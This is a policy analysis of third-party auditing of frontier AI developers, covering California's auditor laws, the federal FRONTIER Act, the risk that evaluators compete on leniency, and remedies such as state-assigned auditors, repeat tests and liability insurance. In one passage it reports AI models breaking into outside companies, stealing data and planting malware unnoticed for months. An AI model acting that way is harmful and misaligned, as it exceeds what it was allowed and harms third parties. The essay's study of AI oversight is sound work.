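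On 18 September, within a week of the first pledge, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked officials for advice on requiring every large frontier developer to host state-designated evaluators for periodic audits. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the resulting recommendations, unveiled on 18 November, would require independent testing through training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that they are not binding and need legislation.

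### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues give the fullest account of what current testing lacks. They propose "frontier AI auditing", in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. This is more demanding than most current testing. The audit would cover the whole company, because a model can do harm even if it is never sold, and good test results for a model don't show that the company protects it from theft.

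They sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much an auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | What it offers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Findings mainly about one system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and their proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | Their near-term goal for the leading developers |
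| AAL-3 | Higher confidence, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The best audits available in early 2026 therefore could not rule out that the developer was misleading the auditor. AI evaluators rely on the candour of those they assess, as the Grenfell inquiry found UKAS had done, though the evaluators often have no alternative.

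Audit conclusions also go out of date quickly. A developer may change the model, the surrounding software or the safeguards at any time, so Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse when one stops being true. An ISO certificate, by contrast, lasts three years.

They identify four main gaps. The field lacks settled quality standards and has too few auditors, developers don't have strong enough incentives to submit to audits, and the technology for the two highest levels doesn't exist yet. To protect auditors' independence, they ask for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that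 make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

The paper has more than 40 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would probably get more work if developers adopted its proposals, though being listed does not mean that an author endorses every claim. The possible conflict of interest is a reason for some caution about how much auditing the paper recommends. It is less of a reason to doubt the paper's description of current practice, since testers have little to gain from admitting that their best work reaches only the lowest level.

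### California registers auditors but requires no audits

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a voluntary status for expert auditors, the independent verification organisation (IVO). AB 1405, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry that ordinary auditors must join. The order of 18 September then brought forward the deadlines for the state agency in charge:

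| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | Registry of AI auditors | IVO status |
| Who needs it | Anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit from 1 January 2029 | Nobody; auditors may apply |
| Agency's deadline in the law | 1 January 2029, to open the registry | 1 January 2028, to publish criteria and procedures |
| Deadline under the order | 1 December 2027 | 1 May 2027 |
| What an auditor risks | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General | Suspension or loss of the status |

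Neither of California's new AI laws requires developers to have an audit, and SB 813 states this explicitly. A developer that wants an audit chooses its own auditor. The title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading about audits.

Under SB 813, an IVO may also charge the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but may not accept terms that tie the payment to the result. This rules out the kind of contract in Bolton and colleagues' credit-rating model, where the agency earns nothing for an unfavourable rating. The developer can still give next year's contract to someone else, as an ISO client can.

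AB 1405 also bars an auditor from taking on a covered audit if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work or, for 12 months, assign anyone who was materially responsible at the client for the matter under audit. It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

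An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. Legislators weakened this rule, and the final law forbids auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a developer can therefore apply the day after finishing, and may well have that in mind while writing the report.

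The laws may also cover less of the current market than they seem to. A "covered" audit examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. That would include an audit of whether a developer follows its published safety framework, but may not include a test of whether a new model can help build a weapon, unless state law comes to depend on the result. Depending on how the agency interprets the definition, much of METR's and Apollo Research's pre-release work could fall outside the registry.

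The public may not see the results either. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the audited company. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding, governance and any changes to its application. But it does not have to name the companies it assessed or disclose what it found, and it may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

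Developers' main reason to buy an audit is the risk of a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the exact meaning of this is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A clean report would help the defendant, and one that listed unresolved faults could help the plaintiff. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer clean reports, though this doesn't establish whether auditors will respond to that preference.

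### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois went further than California by making audits mandatory. In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. This guarantees auditors some demand, and developers can no longer avoid a strict auditor by having no audit. But the mandate does not by itself settle who chooses the auditor. Listed companies must also be audited, and in most countries they still choose and pay their auditors.

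The European Union's AI Act and its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models call for rigorous evaluation of models that pose systemic risks. According to Apollo Research, these evaluations must cover loss of control over an AI system, among other risks. Companies that sign the Code must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The company appoints the evaluator and presumably pays it.

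The Code does not define "appropriate" in concrete terms. It may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to levels of access. They think black-box access with minimal information can meet the "best practice" standard, which might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk. They think a model with much greater capabilities would need grey-box or white-box access and far more information. This is only their interpretation, and a developer in a hurry could argue that its new model is a minor update. Apollo Research wants EU guidelines to specify what state-of-the-art access includes, starting with the model's raw reasoning and a version with fewer safeguards.

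## Would accredited AI evaluators compete on leniency?

No study has yet observed leniency competition among AI evaluators. There has hardly been time, since California doesn't have to publish its criteria for IVOs until May 2027. The prediction that accredited evaluators would compete this way is an argument by analogy with garages, financial auditors and rating agencies. It rests on five premises:

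1. The developer chooses and pays its evaluator.
2. A bad result is costly to the developer.
3. The developer can replace one evaluator with another.
4. Outsiders cannot check the verdict.
5. An evaluator loses little if someone exposes its leniency.

### How well the analogy fits

California's laws let developers choose their evaluators, and a federal bill probably would too. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 and pending in a House committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*), would have the government license and oversee IVOs, according to a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a sponsor. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed IVO, which they would typically select and pay themselves, according to the AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Evaluators that take no fees still depend on the developer for access.

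How much a bad result costs depends on the law. Under California's two laws, an unfavourable verdict doesn't stop a release, and the developer can often influence whether the public sees it. A lenient verdict is therefore worth less today than the sums at stake in the industry suggest. It would be worth far more if verdicts had legal force. In a June draft of the federal bill, an IVO that found an imminent threat would notify the US Attorney General, who could ask a court to step in, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. (Fathom is a non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model.)

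Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model earns €5 million a day and a bad verdict delays it by two weeks, costing the developer €70 million. If the evaluator's entire future business is worth €20 million, that is far too little for it to resist a bribe in Strausz's model. Outright bribery is unlikely, but the gap shows how much the developer could afford to spend on getting its way. The pump workshop, by contrast, can usually satisfy its auditor by calibrating a gauge.

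The weakest premise at present is that developers can replace one evaluator with another. Evaluators tend to specialise, so a developer unhappy with an expert on deceptive models has few alternatives. American companies that would accept only another Big Four auditor also had few alternatives, and the evidence that they successfully shopped for favourable opinions is weaker.

Accreditation could make evaluators interchangeable. A developer that needs a verdict from a licensed evaluator has less reason to care which one gives it. Similarly, bond issuers gained from a generous agency's ratings once the regulator recognised those ratings. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets the state approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). Where audits are voluntary, even an evaluator with no rivals would face some pressure to be lenient, because the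 developer can choose not to be audited.

Outsiders can check some verdicts more easily than they can check an ISO certificate. Anyone can send requests to a released model, but nobody can walk into the workshop and inspect its gauges. This doesn't help with models that a developer uses only internally, versions with the safeguards removed, or audits of whether a company follows its own safety framework. Buyers may struggle even to tell a competent evaluator from an incompetent one. Shea Brown, who runs the AI audit firm BABL AI, says that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate", in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*

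California can suspend an IVO or withdraw its status. But if only four or five evaluators are qualified, an agency will hesitate to close one when the others may lack the staff to take over its work. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that the threat to revoke a licence is realistic only if several private regulators compete and clients can switch between them fairly easily. But easy switching also makes it easier to shop for a lenient evaluator, which increases the temptation that the threat is supposed to deter.

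### Where AI testing is worse placed than ISO certification

A handful of companies develop frontier models, so an AI evaluator that loses a client by being strict might lose a fifth of its business, while an ISO certifier with 500 equal clients would lose 0.2%. By the earlier arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of exposure deters that certifier from favouring a client, but it takes a 10% chance to deter an evaluator with five equal clients.

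ISO certifiers also work to a standard that somebody else wrote, while AI evaluators often agree the criteria with the client. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that "a hundred percent of the time" she helps her clients define what a good result is, because clear standards don't exist. Brown called the field "the Wild West", with no firm standard for how much testing is enough. Both were talking mainly about business uses of AI, but Brundage and colleagues found the same lack of settled standards in frontier testing.

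When criteria are negotiable, an evaluator can agree to lenient ones and then apply them correctly. According to Fathom, the FRONTIER Act sets one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. Somebody still has to decide what is adequate. Where the government has set more detailed rules, the public may not be able to read them. According to Fortune (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that a federal rulebook for AI companies would not work if only the companies knew what was in it.

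Test results are also noisy. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete at least half of a set of dangerous tasks, and a new model's true success rate is 55%. An honest evaluator who tries 20 tasks has about a 25% chance of recording a rate below half. With 100 tasks, the chance is still about 13%. If the developer can commission two independent tests of 20 tasks and use the lower result, its chance of avoiding the safeguards is about 44%. But noise can also make a safe model look dangerous, so a developer that asks for a second opinion may have a good reason.

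Release dates add to the pressure. The workshop can take several weeks to correct a nonconformity while it goes on selling fittings, but a developer racing its rivals wants an answer before launch. If one evaluator asks for three weeks and another offers to finish in five days, the developer may choose the second without seeking leniency. Over time, the evaluators that stay in business will be those willing to work quickly, even though some tests cannot be done quickly.

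### What might keep evaluators strict

Many people who test frontier models took up the work because they worry about what the models could do. Evaluators run by such people gain little from a false pass, and may care more about their findings than their fees. This is probably the market's best protection against leniency now, but it depends on who the evaluators are, and that could change. Hadfield and Clark expect licensing to attract venture capital, and expect today's non-profit evaluators either to raise far more philanthropic money or to become for-profit companies. Large audit firms may enter too. Opinion shopping needs only one lenient licensed evaluator, even if the others are strict.

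Some developers want to know what is wrong with their models. A flaw that lets strangers steal a model or its users' data costs the developer money, so the developer has good reason to hire the tester most likely to find it. Some ISO certificate holders likewise said in surveys that they valued strict audits. Developers have less reason to want a strict tester when a flaw would mainly harm other people, or when finding it would force them to delay a release. Testers competing to find the most flaws may also focus on common, easily detected ones rather than the rare ones that could cause a catastrophe.

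Published reports would help if evaluators controlled them. Anthropic (2026) proposed in a June policy framework that evaluators publish their own reviews of a developer's risk reports and generally be free to write what they like, except for confidential details. Anthropic also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluator. It cites no case of this, but a developer has little obvious reason to invent a fault in its own industry, so the warning deserves some weight. The framework is only a proposal, so it doesn't change what developers can now keep unpublished.

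Public institutes provide a check that ISO certification lacks. When the UK AISI tests a model that a private evaluator has also tested, its results can serve as a rough check on the evaluator's. A private evaluator that expects this has reason to be careful. The comparison works only if both test the same version with similar access, and if someone sees both results.

Accidents are a less reliable check. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in the opinion piece *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about this summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is not quite right for the attack on Hugging Face, whose own security team noticed suspicious activity, so OpenAI could not have counted on secrecy. The argument fits Anthropic better. Its models had broken into three outside companies, stealing data from one and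 planting malware in another. Nobody noticed for months, until Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement.

Even a public accident discredits an evaluator only if the evaluator had examined the behaviour involved and passed the model. An evaluator with a narrow remit can truthfully reply that it was not asked to examine that behaviour.

### The case for competing verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, of Anthropic, first circulated their idea of "regulatory markets" in 2019. In their model, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve them. Each developer must buy regulatory services from one of these regulators but may switch to another. Hadfield and Clark argue that the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because a regulator whose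 results fall short can lose its licence. They also expect competition to attract investment in better testing methods, which they think governments are unlikely to develop themselves.

In terms of the earlier calculation, they accept that clients can leave easily and rely on the government to make leniency likely to be detected and penalized. This is plausible where outcomes are frequent and easy to count. For self-driving cars, one of their examples, a government could compare accident rates under different private regulators.

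Catastrophes are too rare to show which evaluators are careful. Suppose that developers under a careless evaluator face a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and those under a careful one 0.1%. Ten years will pass without a catastrophe about 90% of the time under the first and 99% under the second, so a clean record does little to distinguish them. In Hadfield and Clark's own example for frontier models, the risk of helping someone make a biological weapon, a government expert group would judge whether a testing company's work justified high confidence in a model, rather than count outcomes.

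The licence would therefore enforce quality only as well as those experts could recognise it. If they mainly read procedures, they would have the same difficulty as ISO accreditation bodies. If they also attacked models that a licensed company had already approved, they would be re-examining its verdicts, which is the kind of oversight with the best record in other markets. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments might do something similar for drones by trying to break into systems that a private regulator oversees.

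Fathom makes a closely related argument that a law shouldn't freeze one testing method, because the science will move on, and that competing verifiers will improve their methods while the government revokes the licences of those whose work proves inadequate. The point about frozen methods is strong, since ISO's tables of audit days show how a crude measure can last for years once a rule depends on it. But better methods win business only if clients or the people relying on the verdict recognise and value them, as business customers did with S&P's stricter ratings of insurers. Fathom's own interviews with practitioners suggest that neither group can yet do this for AI evaluators.

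Fathom concedes that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary verification better than mandatory verification, which it favours for catastrophic risks. A developer that volunteers for an audit wants others to believe the result, while one that is required to have an audit may want only a pass, like a driver at a vehicle inspection. But the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom supports, would have verifiers compete in the mandatory part of the market.

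Supporters of the model recognize the danger. In Fathom's podcast discussion *Private Governance*, Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, hoped for a "race to the top." The discussion also covered how to prevent a race to the bottom among certifiers. An earlier summary of Hadfield and Clark's proposal, in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Innovating AI Governance* (2020), says that competition among regulators requires careful market design and a public procedure for regulating the regulators.

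An AI Frontiers essay argues that evaluators whom developers select and pay have a financial incentive that may conflict with high safety standards. It prefers compulsory liability insurance, because insurers would back their assessments with their own capital. The essay describes California's SB 813 as a failed bill that would have shielded developers from lawsuits, but Newsom later signed a version that treats an audit only as relevant evidence in court. This reduces the reward for a lenient verdict, but the essay's main objection still applies because the developer still hires the evaluator.

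A third position divides testing between public and private bodies. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, most of them American, in fields such as aviation, nuclear security and medical software. It judges that auditors chosen by the company they audit are likely to be lenient so that they will be chosen again. That judgment comes from the auditing literature, and the case studies do not measure how well each regime works, so it is not separate evidence for the prediction. The paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals, and estimates that a country like the United States would need hundreds of staff. Private evaluators, under public oversight, would handle black-box tests and audits of companies' security and governance.

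Evidence from other markets supports only part of this division. Black-box tests are good candidates for private evaluators because others can repeat them cheaply. Stein and colleagues prefer to leave governance audits to the market because other industries have standardised them. But these audits look less suitable, since they share the weaknesses of ISO audits.

In an early online exchange among people in AI safety, before there was much of a market for AI evaluation, one participant asked whether competition for large clients would give the most lenient evaluators more market share. Another found this plausible but reported that many colleagues were confident it wouldn't happen, perhaps because the evaluators were few, cared about the risks and got on well with the developers. A third thought a single evaluator was neither achievable nor desirable, and wanted to design incentives that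 made competition useful. METR's Rif Saurous now describes such good relations with developers as a source of soft pressure.

Today's AI evaluators probably compete little on leniency, because they are few, specialised and mostly committed to the work. Such competition would become likely if a law made audits compulsory, treated several licensed evaluators as equivalent and let developers choose among them. Audits of a company's routines would be the most vulnerable to leniency, and tests that others can repeat on a released model would be the least.

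### What leniency would look like

False results are the least likely form, because automated tests leave logs and other testers can sometimes rerun them. Leniency would more probably take forms that an evaluator could defend line by line:

- **Narrower scope.** The evaluator tests the public version of a model and leaves out the more capable one that the company uses internally. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN told Fathom that AI audits generally lack a clear description of what they are evaluating, which makes such gaps easy to miss.
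- **Fewer days.** The evaluator accepts a short deadline and runs fewer tests.
- **Weaker attempts to draw out capabilities.** A model's results depend on the tools, memory and computing budget that the evaluator gives it. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of independent attempts. An evaluator that allows one attempt will report a 10% success rate, while one that allows ten and counts any success will report 65%. The higher figure is a better guide to what a patient attacker could do, provided he can tell which attempt worked.
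- **Softer wording.** "We found no evidence of dangerous capability" and "we had too little time to rule it out" can describe the same test.

All of these also happen for innocent reasons, and the developer may impose the first two. The most suspicious pattern would be evaluators accepting less than they could have insisted on when a client was likely to leave.

### Data that would reveal it

Researchers would need records that developers and evaluators now mostly keep private:

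- Which evaluators each developer approached, which it hired, and whether it renewed contracts less often after unfavourable reports. Hubbard and Bennett and colleagues used similar data on drivers.
- The number of days, test runs and attempts per task in each evaluation, the computing budget, and the level of access.
- Results from private evaluators and public institutes that tested the same version of a model.
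- Draft reports, to compare with what the developer or evaluator published.
- The distance between each result and the threshold in the developer's safety framework. A cluster of results just below the threshold would be suspicious, as it was in Gujarat.
- Changes in existing evaluators' findings after a new rival gets a licence.

With so few developers, ordinary statistics would be almost useless for detecting leniency. Suppose strict evaluators report a serious problem in 60% of evaluations and lenient ones in 40%. Researchers would need about 100 evaluations from each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. If developers commissioned 20 comparable evaluations a year, collecting all 200 would take ten years, and the models and tests would change several times in that period.

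A quicker method would be to plant faults. A participant in the early online exchange suggested sending evaluators a mixture of real models and deliberately flawed ones, without saying which were which. Passing a flawed model would immediately expose an evaluator's mistake, but it would take repeated trials to distinguish leniency from bad luck. The participant also noted that someone could release a flawed model by accident, and that evaluators in a small field might guess which model was real.

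## Which rules would keep accredited AI evaluators strict?

A rule can make an AI evaluator stricter by reducing what it gains from pleasing a client, or by increasing what it stands to lose if someone exposes a lenient verdict. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would require outside assessment of the largest frontier developers, relies mainly on the threat of loss. The measures that worked best in other markets mostly removed the gain as well.

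### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill (H.R. 9925), whose text Rep. Lori Trahan's office published, sets up two kinds of outside examination. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years must hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. One that has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion must also retain a licensed IVO, which judges whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are adequate, including for models the developer uses only internally.

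The developer chooses its IVO. The bill has no rules on who pays the IVO, on fees, on rotation or on switching IVOs. Presumably the developer pays and can switch when the contract ends.

The bill's main safeguards are these:

- The yearly auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These two rules do not cover IVOs. The bill leaves their conflicts of interest to regulations that a new Under Secretary of Commerce would write.
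- An applicant for an IVO licence proposes its own testing methods. The Under Secretary must find that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.
- The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified fail to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The IVO is excused if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer had ignored it.
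- The IVO reports at least every six months, and sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.
- The government can order a further assessment at any time, for example to check an earlier finding.
- The Government Accountability Office reports to Congress every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry.

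### Would these safeguards deter leniency?

The bans on financial interests and on payment by result leave the quasi-rent untouched, because a strict auditor can still lose next year's contract.

Licensing may keep out incompetent applicants. But each IVO writes its own testing plan, so IVOs could compete by proposing lighter methods, and a developer could pick the plan that would cause it the least trouble. To prevent this, the Under Secretary would have to set demanding minimum requirements, which the bill allows.

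Under the bill, the government can revoke an evaluator's licence if a model the evaluator verified fails to keep risk acceptable, even if no disaster has occurred. But the bill defines risk as acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an evaluator could defend nearly any verdict by taking a generous view of the benefits. Unless an accident or a repeat test reveals a failure, the chance of losing the licence is small.

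As in California, the regulator may also be unable to do without any of the few qualified evaluators, so IVOs would take the threat of losing their licence less seriously. Smaller penalties, such as barring a lead assessor or giving the IVO's next assessment to someone else, would be more credible. The bill leaves room for these penalties because it lets the Under Secretary define when an IVO must take corrective action instead of losing its licence.

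The excuse for an IVO that gave a warning is well designed, because it makes an honest report the evaluator's best protection. An IVO could abuse the excuse by listing every conceivable weakness in every report, but the bill limits this by requiring that the remedy the IVO recommended would have worked.

An IVO could also be lenient in the three weeks after its report. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is adequate. An IVO could write a strict report and then accept a vague promise as adequate, which would satisfy the client and still let the IVO point to its warning. The government could argue that the IVO failed in its duties by accepting the promise.

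Another clause would weaken the deterrent by making licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations would enter the market without some protection, since a single judgment could bankrupt them, but this immunity would leave an IVO with little to lose except its licence and reputation.

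Sending reports to the government and the developer at the same time is probably the best of the routine safeguards. It stops a developer from withholding a finished report, as banks could once withhold an unwelcome credit rating. But the bill doesn't stop an IVO from discussing a draft with the developer first.

The yearly market review is too general to deter any particular IVO. But if reviewers recorded which developers changed IVO, and what the previous IVO had last reported, they would have much of the data needed to detect IVOs competing on leniency.

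The bill also attaches fairly mild consequences to an ordinary bad report. A developer must respond to the IVO's recommendations but does not have to follow them, and the government can halt a model only if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom wants the government to have more tools for making companies close gaps early. That would make honest reports more useful, but it would also give developers more to gain from lenient ones, so evaluators would need stronger checks.

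### Where the proposals stand

According to LegiScan, the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the bill's lead sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December.

The sponsors may no longer be working together. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it.

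The rewrite matters for evaluators because the July text would bar states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers. Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, but ten days later she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

California may therefore be able to go further than Congress. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the recommendations that Newsom had ordered. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for developers. IVOs would need a licence and would give regulators unredacted findings, UA.News reports. The most important recommendation for leniency is that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, according to CalMatters.

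Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature, which would have to approve the plan, returns on 7 December, and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through.

### Assignment by a public body

If a public body picks the evaluator, the evaluator no longer risks losing a client by giving a strict verdict. Random assignment was part of the package that removed most false reports in Gujarat, and South Korea's regulator appoints some companies' financial auditors.

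A plain lottery would work badly for frontier AI because the few qualified teams specialise. A draw could assign hacking experts to judge whether a model can help make a biological virus. The agency would need to divide the work by subject and draw lots within each one. Some subjects may have only two or three competent teams, and one of those may have a conflict of interest because its staff used to work for the developer.

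Developers would probably ask for a right to reject evaluators they don't trust with their secrets. Even a limited veto could undo much of the benefit of having the agency assign evaluators. If three evaluators cover a subject and the developer can reject one without giving a reason, it can always exclude the strictest. The agency should accept objections only for stated reasons, such as a past security breach.

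Delay is a smaller problem, because the agency could draw the evaluators at the start of each year, well before any model is ready for testing. A team that knew its assignment early could also prepare its tests.

A more serious drawback is that evaluators with guaranteed work have less reason to improve their methods, which is the strongest argument for a competitive market. The agency could preserve some competition by giving more assignments to teams whose results hold up when someone repeats them, which would reward accuracy instead of the developer's satisfaction. Gillian Hadfield, who argued alongside Clark for letting developers choose among licensed regulators, was one of four experts who advised on California's report. That does not show that she supports state assignment, but her proposal and state assignment are easier to combine than they first appear.

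### A pooled levy

Under a levy, developers would pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators. The inspectors of American auditors already get most of their money in a similar way. An evaluator would still want work, but no single developer could withhold it.

How the fund charges developers affects how thorough the tests are. A levy based on a developer's size is the same whether the evaluator tests for one week or four, so the developer saves no money by pressing for a shorter test. California's report instead proposes a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors, which would finance CalCompute, a public computing service. A 10% surcharge would make every extra week of testing cost the developer 10% more, and the evaluators would receive none of the surcharge.

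Someone must also set the evaluators' pay, because if the fund pays too little, evaluators will cut their tests short, however independent they are. A fixed fee that covers an ordinary test may not cover the cost of the unpublished software vulnerabilities needed for a hard one, so the fund should pay for those separately. The FRONTIER Act already has the Under Secretary collect a fee from large developers, but only to cover registration costs. Extending that fee to pay for assessments would need new legislation, but not a new collection system.

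### How many verdicts would an institute have to repeat?

Repeat tests make a lenient evaluator more likely to be caught, and evidence from other markets supports them more strongly than any other form of oversight. The FRONTIER Act allows repeat tests but does not require them, or require that a different IVO conduct them. A rival IVO might exaggerate faults to win the client, or go easy on the first IVO because it expects that IVO to check its work later. A public body such as CAISI has neither motive.

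Suppose an institute repeats the tests behind *n* of an evaluator's favourable verdicts, picked at random. If a share *q* of those verdicts are undeserved, and a repeat test recognises an undeserved one with probability *r*, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *qr*)ⁿ

The number of repeats needed for a 95% chance is:

| Share of favourable verdicts that are undeserved | Repeats always recognise them | Repeats recognise half |
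|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 20% | 14 | 29 |

These numbers are large for such a small market. An IVO that serves two developers and reports on each every six months delivers four verdicts a year. Even if one in five verdicts were undeserved and the institute repeated every evaluation without error, it would take three and a half years to repeat 14.

One bad verdict is also weak evidence of leniency. An honest evaluator that wrongly passes 5% of cases would have about a 51% chance of at least one wrong pass in 14 repeats. To reliably distinguish it from one that wrongly passes 20%, the institute would need about 50 repeats. If it treated six or more wrong passes as proof of leniency, it would catch the lenient evaluator about 95% of the time and accuse the honest one about 4% of the time.

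One way round the shortage is to repeat individual measurements, as the engineers in Gujarat did, because a single report may rest on dozens of separate tests. But errors within one report tend to have a common cause, so the institute learns less from 30 measurements in one report than from 30 in different reports. And the overall judgement that a company's precautions are adequate can't be split into separate measurements.

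The other is to aim for deterrence instead of proof. By the earlier arithmetic, an evaluator with five equal clients stops favouring one of them when its chance of exposure reaches about 10%. An institute could create that chance by repeating one evaluation in five and recognising half of the undeserved verdicts among them. This assumes that an exposed evaluator loses all its business. If it lost only one client's worth, the chance would have to be 50%.

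For the institute to repeat a test, the developer would have to store the exact model, surrounding software and safeguards that the evaluator examined, since a later version may behave differently. The institute would also need the same access as the evaluator, so a second team would learn how to get round the model's protections. Repeating the test after release avoids delay, but the institute would then find a dangerous model only once the public has it. For the most dangerous capabilities, the institute should probably test the model at the same time as the private evaluator, even though that takes up scarce staff.

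### Rotating people and recording every engagement

The evidence on rotation favours changing the people who do the evaluations and keeping the same organisation. A new evaluation team has to learn the developer's systems, and there are so few evaluators that developers forced to change organisation would soon run out of candidates.

The five-year limit on American audit partners would be far too long for lead assessors, who could sign ten reports in a row at two a year. Recalls were less likely when a different FDA investigator had visited between two inspections by the same one, so two lead assessors could take turns, and neither would have to relearn the company from scratch. The case for alternating is strongest when evaluators are stationed inside a developer's offices. The drawbacks are that more people learn the developer's secrets and that small evaluators may not have two qualified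 leaders.

Rotation does nothing about opinion shopping. To discourage it, evaluators could record every engagement in a register when they first receive access to a model, and later add how it ended. American rules requiring companies to disclose a change of auditor did not stop opinion shopping, but they applied only after a company had replaced its auditor. The register would also show tests that a developer commissioned separately or abandoned before they were finished.

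The gain can be large even if every evaluator is honest. In the earlier example, a developer that shows only the lower of two test results has a 44% chance of avoiding extra safeguards. If the regulator sees both results and combines them, the chance falls to about 21%.

California will need a rule like this. According to Mondaq, the state must let audits done under similar requirements count towards SB 813, provided that someone checks for gaps. This avoids paying twice for the same work, but a developer with several such audits could submit only the most favorable one.

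A register costs little and delays nothing, but an entry could reveal that an unreleased model exists, so the regulator could keep entries confidential until release. It would be harder to stop developers from informally sounding out evaluators before giving them access, and a few questions about methods might be enough to identify the most lenient one.

### Compulsory liability insurance

The AI Frontiers essay proposes replacing verifiers chosen by developers with compulsory liability insurance for the harm a developer's models might do. Insurers would need to assess that risk before setting a price, and an insurer that was too lenient would have to pay the resulting claims. By contrast, an IVO under the FRONTIER Act would lose no money even after a catastrophe, unless it had committed wilful misconduct.

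The developer would still choose its insurer, and insurers would compete for its business. But a lenient insurer would have to pay the resulting claims even if nobody detected its leniency. Insurers would probably hire some of the same testers that developers hire now, but those testers would be working for a client that loses money from a false pass.

This should work well for harm that is fairly frequent and of moderate size, such as this summer's break-ins by AI agents. It is much weaker for catastrophes, because an insurer cannot lose more than it has. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its insurer has $5 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $50 million, so it could sell the cover for $60 million and profit on average. Careful testing that cut the risk to 0.1% would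 prevent $900 million of expected damage a year but save the insurer only $45 million, so the insurer would pay no more than that for the testing.

Experience would not correct insurance prices quickly, because an insurer that asked no questions would probably go ten years without a claim and look more profitable than a careful rival.

A law could require much more cover, spread over many insurers. But if insurers refused to offer it at any price, the requirement would amount to a ban on frontier models. Governments could instead promise to pay losses above a limit. That would make cover available but leave insurers with no reason to worry about the largest disasters.
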